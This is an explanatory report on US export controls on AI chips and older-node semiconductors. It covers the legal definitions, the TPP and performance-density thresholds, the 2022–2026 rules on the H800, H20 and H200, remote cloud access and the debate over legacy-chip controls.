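# Extending US export controls to older-node chips and to Chinese use of cloud computing

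## Chips, process nodes, rented computing and US export law

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. Some efforts to extend these restrictions target chips made with older processes, which are used in cars, appliances and weapons, and the tools for making those chips. Others target Chinese companies that use restricted chips by renting time in data centres outside China. The two issues have little in common technically, but they involve the same body of law, and arguments about either quickly become arguments about definitions.

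### Process nodes and the two legal lines

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries transistors, the tiny switches it uses to calculate and store information. A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology, which the industry names by a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). A smaller number means a newer process and more transistors in the same area. According to Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice*, a study of Chinese chipmakers, Apple's A4 phone processor, made on a 45-nanometre process, had 149 million transistors, while the later A16, made on a 4-nanometre process, has 16 billion.

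The length in a process node's name once matched a real dimension of the transistor. On recent processes it is closer to a label, and US export regulations take the figure from a 2016 industry roadmap rather than from measurements of the chip. The transistor's shape is a more reliable guide. Older processes use planar transistors, which lie flat on the silicon. These leak current when they are very small, so manufacturers began to stand the conducting channel upright as a fin, with the controlling gate wrapped around it (a "FinFET"). Much of the industry made that change at the generation called 16 or 14 nanometres, depending on the manufacturer. The last planar generation to be very widely used was 28 nanometres.

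US law sets a threshold on each side of this change. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Legacy semiconductor* section covers logic chips (chips that calculate, as opposed to memory) of the 28-nanometre generation or older. It was written for the conditions on subsidies under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that funds chip factories in the United States, and not for export controls. It excludes any chip with post-planar transistors. It also excludes chips that the government classes as critical to national security and chips with advanced three-dimensional packaging, even if they are made with an old process.

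The other line comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Its regulations treat a logic chip as "advanced-node" if it is made on a 16/14-nanometre or smaller process, or if it has non-planar transistors of any size. Memory chips have separate thresholds. The 16/14 threshold tightened the restrictions on at least one company, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Before October 2022, the restrictions on SMIC applied to technology below 10 nanometres, and trade at 14 nanometres and above continued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022).

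Logic chips with flat (planar) transistors at about 20 and 22 nanometres fall between the two lines and are neither legacy nor advanced. A 22-nanometre chip with fin-shaped transistors is advanced. This gap matters mostly for reading statistics, because industry figures often group capacity as "20–45 nanometres" and so include some chips that are not legally "legacy". Manufacturing equipment is even harder to classify, because the same technology can serve both older and advanced nodes. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that SMIC produced a 7-nanometre phone processor with deep-ultraviolet lithography, an older printing technology that is also used for older nodes.

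### What older-node chips do

Chips made on 28-nanometre or larger processes are called legacy, mature, trailing-edge, lagging-edge or foundational. Most of these names suggest obsolescence, which is misleading because many kinds of chip gain nothing from smaller transistors. These include power chips, which switch and convert electric current, analogue chips, which handle continuous signals such as sound or temperature, and microcontrollers. A microcontroller is a complete small computer on one chip, with a narrow job such as reading a sensor and starting a pump. Most are made on processes between 20 and 180 nanometres, and they run at megahertz speeds, compared with gigahertz for a phone processor. Rhodium Group points out that in these markets a chip made at 28, 45 or even 90 nanometres can be the state of the art. Buyers of microcontrollers care about price, built-in features and the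 quality of the programming tools.

The industry calls the 28-nanometre process the "forever node" because it is cheap and good enough for many automotive and industrial products. Rhodium Group's study *Thin Ice* lists cars, aircraft, fighter jets, medical devices and farm machinery among the products that depend on older-node chips, usually alongside newer ones. A modern car contains hundreds of chips. The US International Trade Commission estimated that a typical electric vehicle contains more than $1,000 worth of semiconductors, compared with about $330 in a conventional one. During the pandemic, the lack of a single cheap chip could stop an assembly line, and some buyers received new cars without heated seats.

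How easily a manufacturer can switch chip suppliers depends on the chip and the product. A power or analogue chip generally has no software tied to it, so in theory a manufacturer can replace it with a rival's part. A microcontroller runs proprietary code, so a manufacturer that switches may have to rework the product around the new one. Car makers take even longer to switch because a car lasts about 15 years, its chips need safety certification, and the supplier has to guarantee the same part for years. Manufacturers would therefore adjust to a ban or tariff on Chinese older-node chips at very different speeds.

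### AI chips, and how regulators measure them

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, to improve its output. Nearly all of the work is multiplying and adding numbers in large grids, and an AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 is built to do a huge number of these operations at once.

One chip still has far too little memory and speed to train a large language model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 530 billion parameters, a size Nvidia has used in its own benchmarks, takes up about 1,060 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Fourteen H100s could barely hold it, and training needs a good deal more memory for intermediate results. If a training run takes 10^25 operations, a plausible figure for a large language model, a single H100 running at its full rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic would need about 160 years, while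 ten thousand of them, perfectly coordinated, would need about six days.

Coordinating the chips is the hard part. The developer splits the model, the training data or both across them. Each chip works on its share, then the chips exchange results, update the parameters and repeat. Slow connections leave expensive chips idle, which is why NVIDIA (2022) devoted so much of its technical description of the H100 to the links between chips. Its NVLink connection moves 900 gigabytes per second, about seven times the rate of the standard connection inside a server, and switches can join up to 256 chips this way. Larger clusters add a further network. A developer therefore needs many chips in one well-connected installation and the electricity to run them.

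To decide which chips to restrict, BIS needed a measure that manufacturers could work out from a datasheet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula for total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate, in trillions of times per second, at which the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. Datasheets count that step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. For a chip with several processing units, the TPP is the sum over all of them. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

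For the fastest version of the H100, for example, NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that gains speed by skipping zeros. The rule counts only the dense rate, without sparsity. According to the NVIDIA datasheet, that rate is half as high, or 1,979 trillion operations per second. This figure already counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length is meant to stop manufacturers from lowering a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision.

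The main threshold in the 2023 rule is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The T820, a phone chip from the Chinese designer UNISOC, has a TPP of 64, based on the 8 trillion 8-bit operations per second that its AI unit performs. Yet the T820 is an advanced-node chip, made on a 6-nanometre process. A rule based on node, which describes how a chip is made, will therefore catch different products from a rule based on TPP, which measures how much a chip can calculate.

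People often confuse older-node chips with weaker AI chips, and the phrase "lagging-edge chips" adds to the confusion. It usually means older-node chips, but some people also apply it loosely to the reduced-performance or earlier-generation AI chips that Nvidia and its competitors sell to China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes several of these. Nvidia slowed the connection between chips for the H800, and the H20 is an H100 with fewer working cores, adjusted for running finished models. These chips lag only in comparison with Nvidia's best products. The H100 family is made on a process far below the 16/14-nanometre line, and no older-node factory could make it.

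For weaker AI chips, the policy question is how much computing power China should be able to buy. For older-node chips, the main questions are whether other countries will come to depend on Chinese factories and whether subsidised Chinese output will drive competitors out of business. Arguments for restricting one kind of chip therefore seldom support restricting the other.

### What a cloud provider rents out

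Most organisations that use AI chips do not own them. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes cloud computing as renting chips' computing power over the internet, from anywhere and without physical access to the hardware. The cloud provider buys the chips, houses them in a data centre, and supplies power, cooling and network connections. The customer uploads data and programs, runs the programs, and can download and keep the finished model when a training run ends. Small users may pay by the hour, while large AI developers are more likely to reserve a whole cluster. In Southeast Asia, contracts for whole clusters run for five to seven years.

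Colocation providers rent out space, power and cooling for customers' own servers. The distinction matters in law because colocation customers, unlike cloud customers, have to acquire the chips.

Rented chips work as well as owned ones for training a large model. Physical possession still matters for some uses, and Tan gives autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions as examples. Lennart Heim, a computing policy researcher, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that chips differ from ordinary arms because a buyer must have a missile to use it, whereas anyone with a connection can "dial in remotely" to an AI chip. A customer in Shanghai can therefore use an American-designed chip that is located in Malaysia and owned by a Japanese company.

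### How an export control works

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gave the president standing authority to control exports of "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses, for reasons of national security and foreign policy. For most of the previous quarter-century, the system had relied on emergency powers. BIS administers the controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), in consultation with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy.

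An export control usually requires the exporter to apply to BIS for a licence. The regulations specify whether officials review the application with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case. A presumption of denial is close to a ban. A licence can also carry conditions that bind the buyer after delivery. For example, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires the recipient of certain chips to run know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised parties from gaining remote access.

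Several facts can trigger the licence requirement. One is the item itself. The Commerce Control List describes sensitive goods, software and technology in numbered entries, and AI chips above the TPP thresholds fall under entry 3A090. Most trade does not need a licence on this ground. The Congressional Research Service counted $124.6 billion of US goods exports to China in 2020. Items on the list made up $22.6 billion of that, and only $478 million of those items needed a licence.

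Whether an export needs a licence can also depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names companies and people that the government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and a supplier typically needs a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods that appear on no control list. The list's weakness is that it covers only the parties it names. For example, Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, sold its Honor phone business in 2020, and BIS never listed Honor, which resumed dealing with American suppliers. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, but in November 2025 it suspended that change until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

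An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item. Since 2022, equipment that would otherwise ship freely has needed a licence if it is going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced-node chips. This requirement applies only if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, where the equipment is going and what it will be used for.

These controls would achieve little if they covered only goods shipped from the United States, because TSMC, a company in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's best chips. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to certain items made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used it against Huawei in 2020. TSMC's factories contain American machines, so chips that TSMC made for Huawei in Taiwan became subject to US licensing even though they had never been in the United States. BIS's *Foreign-Produced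 Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied the same technique to chipmaking equipment.

The controls also depend on destination, and the regulations sort countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Macau is not in the group, so the rules name it separately. Several provisions depend on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, as well as on where the items are delivered. Under the 2023 rule, for example, an application to send AI chips to a company in the United Arab Emirates began with a presumption of approval, unless the company was a subsidiary of a Chinese one.

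All of these triggers require someone to send an item to someone else, but a cloud customer receives no item. In May 2026, Tan wrote that Chinese companies were still free to rent the chips they were forbidden to buy, even from data centres inside the United States.

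## Where the line on AI chips was drawn in 2022 and how it has moved since

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced controls on AI chip exports to all of China. Earlier restrictions had fallen mostly on named companies such as Huawei. BIS gave as one reason for going further "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing the barriers between its civilian and military industries, which makes it hard for an exporter to tell how a product will be used. The agency wanted to stop China from using American chips to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up battlefield decisions and run mass surveillance.

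The goal was also more ambitious than before. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022) told exporters that the United States had previously tried to keep a relative advantage over its competitors, but now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

### The October 2022 rule

An AI chip needed a licence only if it met two thresholds. The first was calculating power of 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 300 by 16 gives 4,800, which BIS later kept as its main threshold for total processing performance (TPP). The second was interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Slow links make a chip less useful for training large models. The law firm Covington (2022) gives the legal threshold as 600 gigabytes per second or more, totalled across both directions and excluding connections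 to volatile memory.

Most licence applications faced a presumption of denial. A separate end-use control covered items for Chinese supercomputers that fit at least 100 petaflops of computing capacity (10^17 operations per second on 64-bit numbers) within a set volume.

The other half of the rule dealt with chip factories. Some advanced tools that only American companies made now needed a licence for any destination in China. Other American tools and parts needed one only if they were going to a factory making advanced-node logic chips, DRAM (a computer's working memory) at 18 nanometres or below, or NAND (flash storage) with 128 or more layers. Suppliers who did not know what a factory produced also needed a licence. Americans could no longer service equipment in the restricted factories without a licence, and BIS restricted parts for China's own makers of chip tools. BIS reviewed licence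 applications case by case for factories in China that belonged to American or allied companies.

Kendler said BIS had drawn the controls narrowly, to catch only "the most advanced chips and supercomputers that exist today" and spare ordinary trade. A Chinese factory working at 28 nanometres could therefore still buy most American tools. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, an early assessment of the controls, describes Chinese chipmakers shifting towards older nodes with state money, and stockpiling Dutch and Japanese machines before those countries' own restrictions took full effect. The chip controls covered shipments to China and transfers within it, but not purchases by a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere or the renting of chips. They also applied only to chips that met both of two thresholds, so a manufacturer could avoid them by keeping a chip below one.

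### The A800, the H800 and the October 2023 rule

Nvidia made Chinese versions of its two best AI chips, the A100 and H100, and named them the A800 and H800. According to the Congressional Research Service, it slowed the link between chips to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model, so the slower link did not rule out serious AI work.

The H800 has the same computing power as the H100, with a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 threshold. But its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, and the rule covered only chips with links of 600 or more, so Nvidia could sell the H800 in China without a licence.

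In October 2023 BIS dropped interconnect speed from the test and restricted any chip that exceeded either a performance threshold or a new "performance density" threshold (National Law Review, 2023). This restricted the H800 regardless of its interconnect speed, because its performance score of 15,800 exceeded the threshold of 4,800.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic silicon that uses non-planar transistors. The H100 has 814 square millimetres of it, so its performance density is 15,800 ÷ 814, or about 19.4, the same as the H800's.

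The second measure, performance density, is meant to stop manufacturers from dividing a powerful processor into several small ones and selling them together. Suppose Nvidia split the H100's design into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,950, which is under 4,800, but it would also have a quarter of the area, so its performance density would still be 19.4. Adding older-node silicon to make the chip bigger would not lower the density either, because planar transistors do not count towards the area.

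For chips sold for data centres, the 2023 rule set two levels of control:

| Requirement | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notice to BIS before export | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Notice to BIS before export | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

BIS closed the gap for foreign subsidiaries at the same time by requiring a licence worldwide for sales of controlled chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2023). The rule exempted most consumer chips, but exporters had to notify BIS about a few high-end gaming ones. Fixed thresholds tend to cover more ordinary products as chips improve, and this was already happening in 2023. After Nvidia limited Chinese distribution of its RTX 4090 gaming card,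 CSIS found some online shops in China asking $5,500 to $6,900 for it, about three times Nvidia's price.

### The H20, stopped and then allowed

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below the new rule's thresholds, so it needed neither a licence nor a notice. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, against a threshold of 2,400. Its silicon is the same size as the H100's, which gives it a performance density of about 2.9, against a threshold of 3.2.

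The H20 is weak by these measures, with less than a sixth of the H100's calculating power, but it performs much better when running finished models. A language model has to read its parameters from memory to write each new word, so memory speed often matters more than calculating speed. Nvidia gave the H20 fast memory, which neither TPP nor performance density measures.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales by telling Nvidia that the chip needed a licence, leaving the published thresholds unchanged. It reversed course in July, and in August BIS approved sales of the H20 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out two possible legal obstacles: the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and the export control statute forbids BIS to charge fees for licences.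 Former officials objected more broadly that the administration was trading national security controls for money and concessions, when earlier administrations had refused to bargain over them.

According to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), the Chinese government told companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns. Khawam thinks it more likely wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and hold out for something better.

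### The rule of 15 January 2026

In December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. This chip has the same computing power as the H100 but more and faster memory, and its total processing performance (TPP) is more than six times the H20's.

BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. It now reviews applications to export a chip from the United States to China or Macau case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth (the rate at which it reads and writes memory) is below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Baker McKenzie, 2026). AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, falls just below these limits. The H100, one of the chips that prompted the original controls, also qualifies for this review, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation is too powerful.

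The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total shipped to customers in the United States, so if Nvidia had shipped a million H200s at home, it could send up to 500,000 to China. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, but it may test a sample from a batch.

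Several of the rule's conditions concern how the chips are used after delivery. The buyer must run know-your-customer checks, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other countries. If the buyer is a cloud provider, the exporter must also vouch that the provider will not pass models trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. No military user may have access, in person or remotely. BIS was therefore regulating remote access through the terms of a chip sale ten months before it issued a general rule for doing so.

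Testing the chips in the United States is also meant to raise revenue. Direct shipments to China from third countries, including TSMC's from Taiwan, still face a presumption of denial. To get the easier treatment, the chips must first enter the United States, where a presidential proclamation issued the same week imposes a 25% import duty on them. Because the duty is collected on import, it is not formally an export tax, although Khawam notes that critics still question its legality.

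The presumption of denial also remains for Chinese companies' facilities outside China. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Malaysia.

Case-by-case review did not lead to steady trade. Washington's terms delayed shipments, and Beijing reportedly approved purchases only if companies also bought Chinese chips. By late 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026). It still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

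### Whether to sell weaker AI chips

David Sacks, the White House AI and crypto czar when the January rule appeared, made the administration's case for selling. He argued that it is better to have Chinese AI run on American chips, which gives Washington some leverage, than to push China into building its own. On this view, the controls had handed market share to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon and cost American companies revenue. CSIS had raised a related worry soon after the 2023 rule, noting that American chip companies fund research from sales and that China is the largest customer for many of them. It also called the idea that controls could significantly slow China "a hypothesis—nothing more".

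Critics answer that China most lacks advanced chips. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls the shortage the central bottleneck keeping China from overtaking the United States in AI. Khawam calculates that the 50% cap would have let in nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Alibaba's top AI scientist made a similar point about the shortage at a conference in January 2026, saying there was at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of a lack of compute.

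Critics also doubt that the conditions can work. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, note that a buyer can move chips once they are in China, and that the most likely buyers have documented ties to China's military. The Defense Department lists Tencent, for example, as a Chinese military company. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, concludes that no policy of selling AI chips to China can be permissive, enforceable and safe at once, and would ban all such sales.

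The evidence for Sacks's argument about dependence is weaker than the evidence for the revenue argument. The dependence argument holds only if China will put less effort into its own chips when it can buy American ones. China has had a policy of building a complete chip industry since 2014, and kept it even when its companies could buy almost anything. When Washington offered the H20 and then the H200, Beijing held back purchases and protected its own manufacturers. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media that the purpose of importing chips was "to catch up better". If Beijing already protects Huawei from American competition, an American ban adds less protection. The revenue argument depends on Beijing letting companies buy American chips.

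### The ban in the defence bill

Members of Congress from both parties responded to the H200 decision with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. The bill borrows a procedure from the law on arms sales. The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing chips such as the H200 for China, and Congress could pass a resolution to block the sale, though the president could veto it. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales, and none has stopped a sale. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, stresses that it would also require certification that sales to China will not leave American customers short of chips.

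The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, would require refusal of export licences to China for more powerful chips. This ban starts at a TPP of 21,000, or at a performance density of 21 for any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600. The H200, with a performance density of 19.4, falls just outside the ban, while Blackwell chips are well within it. The bill also targets Nvidia's practice of designing chips to fit the rules. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the ban starts at a TPP of 4,800, or lower if performance density is high enough. A new chip with the H800's computing power would therefore be illegal to sell to China, even though the older H200 would not be. A new chip like the H20 would escape the ban, but its fast memory would bring it under the licence and notification rules.

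Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's annual defence bill in July, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. An earlier proposal to put American chip buyers first had also passed the Senate, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. The AI OVERWATCH Act survived the negotiations, together with a bill on tracking chips and another on chipmaking tools.

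A senior House Republican released the final text of the defense bill on 8 December 2026, and the House was due to vote on it as early as that week. McGuire says in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) that the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips. The Senate's April version had set no time limit on the ban. BIS already refuses Blackwell sales to China as a matter of policy, so the ban's immediate effect would be to stop the president from changing that policy as he did for the H20 and H200.

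## The proposal to control older-node chips and the turn to tariffs, 2023 to 2025

The controls of October 2022 covered only advanced nodes, so Chinese chipmakers could still buy most of the tools for older nodes, and state funding shifted to those. By late 2023 several people in Washington were arguing that the government had neglected the more important part of the industry, but they disagreed on the remedy. Some wanted export controls, which limit what American and allied companies send to China. Others wanted to keep Chinese chips out of American products, which would require tariffs and purchasing rules.

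### China's share of older-node capacity

Rhodium Group estimated in *Thin Ice* that China made about 31% of the world's older-node chips at the end of 2023, up from 17% in 2015. In October 2023 TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, expected China's share of capacity to rise from 29% to 33% by 2027 while Taiwan's fell from 49% to 42%, according to Asia Times. By May 2024 Rhodium was citing a TrendForce forecast of 39% for 2027.

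Much of the growth was still only planned. Rhodium counted plans for about 4 million more wafers a month in China and 3.3 million in the rest of the world. (A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory makes chips, often thousands at a time.) In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* estimated that China would account for almost half of all new older-node capacity over the next three to five years. The steepest rise would be between 20 and 40 nanometres, where announced investments would more than triple Chinese capacity. That range includes the 28-nanometre process and many microcontrollers.

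Chinese companies supplied only about 12% of the chips sold in China in 2023, according to figures Rhodium collected. Their share was higher in power chips (23% in 2021) and analogue chips (14% in 2022), up from about 6% in each. Much of the new capacity therefore had potential customers at home. Foreign chipmakers stood to lose business in China, but whether Chinese companies would also export large numbers of chips depended on how fast Chinese demand grew.

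### The case for controls

Nazak Nikakhtar, a trade lawyer and former acting head of BIS, made the most direct call for export controls in November 2023. Export Compliance Daily's *US Is Late to Export Controls for Legacy Chips* reported that she wanted licence requirements for chips of 28 nanometres and above. She argued that China was building more capacity than it needed in order to drive competitors out of the market. TSMC and American companies partly fund the development of 3- and 5-nanometre chips with sales of older ones, so she argued that losing the market for older chips would eventually weaken their advanced chip business too.

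Taken literally, her proposal would not slow Chinese chip production. A licence requirement on American older-node chips would remove a competitor from the Chinese market, which would further Beijing's existing policy of replacing foreign suppliers. To hold back Chinese production, Washington would have to control exports of chipmaking machines. Nikakhtar also gave a reason to do so when she complained that China had bought Dutch deep-ultraviolet lithography machines "really without restrictions" and used them to reach 7 nanometres.

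The Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, had warned a month earlier that restricting only advanced tools might push China into dominating older-node chips. It also found that Chinese chips cost 20% to more than 30% less than foreign equivalents in 2022 and 2023. *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War*, a July 2024 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, used that figure to argue for trade barriers. On 8 January 2024, the bipartisan House Select Committee on China wrote to the Commerce Secretary and the US Trade Representative, warning that China was about to flood world markets. The committee proposed "component tariffs", which would tax finished products for the Chinese chips inside them.

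These advocates tended to treat three separate worries as one: that the United States would come to depend on Chinese supply, that subsidised overcapacity would ruin other producers, and that older-node production would help China's military and its AI industry. The worries rest on different evidence, and a measure that addresses one may do nothing about the others.

If the United States depends on Chinese chips, Beijing could withhold them in a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists memo lists cases in which China used trade to punish Japan, Norway, South Korea, Australia and Lithuania, and suggests that China has treated the United States more gently because it lacks the leverage. American reliance on Chinese chips might also encourage Beijing to think it could tolerate the consequences of attacking Taiwan. If China took the island, it could control about 75% of older-node production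 by 2027. Rhodium cites China's export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. After the controls were imposed in August 2023, shipments to most countries recovered, but those to the United States and the Netherlands stayed at zero. Even without a political dispute, Chinese factories would probably serve Chinese customers first in a shortage.

In early 2024 the evidence for overcapacity was mixed, and a flood of Chinese chips was still only a forecast. China had spent more than $150 billion on subsidies in a decade, and its contract chipmakers were investing far more relative to their sales than foreign competitors were. According to a Chinese trade publication that Rhodium cites, SMIC and two other Chinese companies were winning customers from GlobalFoundries, Samsung and the Taiwanese company PSMC with lower prices, and foreign competitors responded by cutting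 theirs by 10% to 30%. But Chinese chipmakers were reporting utilisation rates close to the world average, and idle factories would be the clearest sign of overcapacity. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge Group told the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* that fears of overcapacity were "a little bit fanciful right now", since China still imported most of its chips.

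The military argument starts from Triolo's observation that most basic military systems use older-node chips. The chips matter, then, but China could already make many of them, so controls would have been late. Nobody trains large models on 28-nanometre chips, so the connection to AI is indirect and comes from the factory equipment. ASML's NXT:1980, a Dutch lithography machine that China could still buy in early 2024, prints 38-nanometre features in a single exposure and can make chips down to 7 nanometres with repeated exposures, according to Asia Times. A factory could order it for car chips and later use it for AI chips. This is the best reason for an export control on older-node tools, and it has little to do with tariffs or cheap imports.

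### Why BIS declined

Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS, said at the US embassy in Tokyo in 2024 that there was "no interest" in extending the restrictions to mature or legacy chips, according to EMSNow's *US won’t restrict exports of ‘mature chips’ to China*. Her reason was the one BIS had given in 2022, that the controls should address a national security threat "and nothing more". This answers the worry about subsidies, which is mainly commercial, but is less convincing as an answer to the worries about dependence and shared machines.

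Rhodium had more practical reasons for calling export controls a "messier option" than tariffs, cybersecurity rules or purchasing bans. Washington was already struggling to distinguish tools for advanced nodes from tools for older ones. Extending the controls might produce a leakier system, so Rhodium expected BIS to put tighter restrictions on named Chinese companies instead. Those restrictions would make it harder for a listed chipmaker to buy American tools but would not stop American companies from buying its chips.

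The overlap between tools is a serious problem for a rule that stops at 16/14 nanometres, because the exporter has to find out whether a Chinese factory will use a machine to make older chips or more advanced ones. The problem would be smaller if the United States and its allies refused to sell China any immersion lithography machine (the type that prints through a film of water), because exporters would not need to know which chips the buyer planned to make. This broader rule would be easier to define, but it would reduce sales more and need more help from allies.

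The need for allied consent is harder to get around. ASML is Dutch, and the Dutch and German governments argued that wider controls would speed up China's replacement of foreign technology and cost their own companies revenue. European chipmakers were also deepening their ties to China. In 2023 STMicroelectronics announced a joint venture there, and Bosch signed a ten-year, $1 billion contract to develop power modules in Suzhou. Washington could have used the foreign direct product rule to restrict sales of European machines without allied consent. Yet in spring 2024 it was still pressing the Dutch to stop servicing certain advanced tools already in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Are ‘Messier Option’ to Address Legacy Chip Concerns, Researchers Say*. Agreement on less advanced tools would have been even harder to reach.

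The cost in lost sales would have varied by company. In the year to mid-2024, nearly half the sales of ASML and of Lam Research, an American toolmaker, went to China, so a ban would have hurt both immediately. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) described China as both the largest market for American chips and a growing competitor. An American chipmaker might therefore gain from a ban on tools that held back its Chinese rivals, then lose that gain if Beijing shut it out of the Chinese market. Nikakhtar replied that companies were already losing these sales to Chinese overcapacity. That may be right for chipmakers in the long run, but the argument does not apply to toolmakers' lost sales.

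The risk of retaliation does not clearly favour tariffs over export controls. Beijing restricted exports of gallium and germanium after the US imposed controls on advanced chips, but it also objected to much milder measures, including a survey that Commerce Minister Wang Wentao complained about to his American counterpart, Gina Raimondo, in January 2024.

The Federation of American Scientists memo also argued that controls on older-node tools might have worked five or ten years earlier but now came too late. China had been the world's largest buyer of chipmaking equipment since 2020 and had stockpiled foreign machines. Its own toolmakers were also improving. Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment could already supply some etching tools for 28-nanometre production, and Shanghai Microelectronics Equipment reportedly hoped to reveal a 28-nanometre lithography machine soon. The argument is convincing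 for factories that already had their equipment, but less so for those still being planned, especially in lithography, where the Chinese alternative had not yet been unveiled. The idea of controlling older-node tools returned in 2026 with the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking tools.

### The Commerce Department's survey

BIS ran the survey that Wang complained about to find out how many Chinese-made older-node chips American companies were using. It questioned 97 companies that put chips into products, with combined revenue of nearly $3 trillion, and 22 organisations that supply chips. It published the results in December 2024.

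Of the chip-buying companies BIS surveyed, 44% could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned contract factories, 38% said that some did, and 17% could rule it out. Chips rarely carry any sign of where they were made, and companies often buy them through distributors. Brand names did not help either, because virtually all the Chinese-made chips in the survey came from American or European designers.

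From the answers it did get, BIS estimated that products accounting for about two-thirds of revenue contained Chinese-made chips, but that these made up only 2.8% of all chips by number and 1.3% by value. The average car in the survey had more than 1,700 chips, so at 2.8%, nearly 50 of them would be Chinese. Three large companies accounted for 80% of the estimated Chinese chips, which makes the averages less reliable than the size of the sample suggests.

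American industry was buying few Chinese chips, so it was not yet dependent on them in the ordinary sense. But how widely the chips were spread across products also mattered, because a product with a thousand chips may be unsaleable without one of them. The harm from losing a chip depends on how quickly the manufacturer can find a substitute. The surveyed suppliers said no other factory was available for 31% of the chips they sourced from Chinese-owned factories. They were already using a second factory for another 41%.

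The survey gave some support to the complaint about prices. Where suppliers could compare, 72% of wafers were cheaper at the Chinese factory, and the median price was 10% lower. Silverado reported a larger gap, but it compared chip prices, while BIS compared what contract factories charged American customers for wafers. Some suppliers told BIS that nobody outside China wanted the work. One wrote that "no other region is growing mature node capacity like China". Even so, only 32% of suppliers expected to use more contract manufacturing in China by 2032, although 77% expected to use more of it overall.

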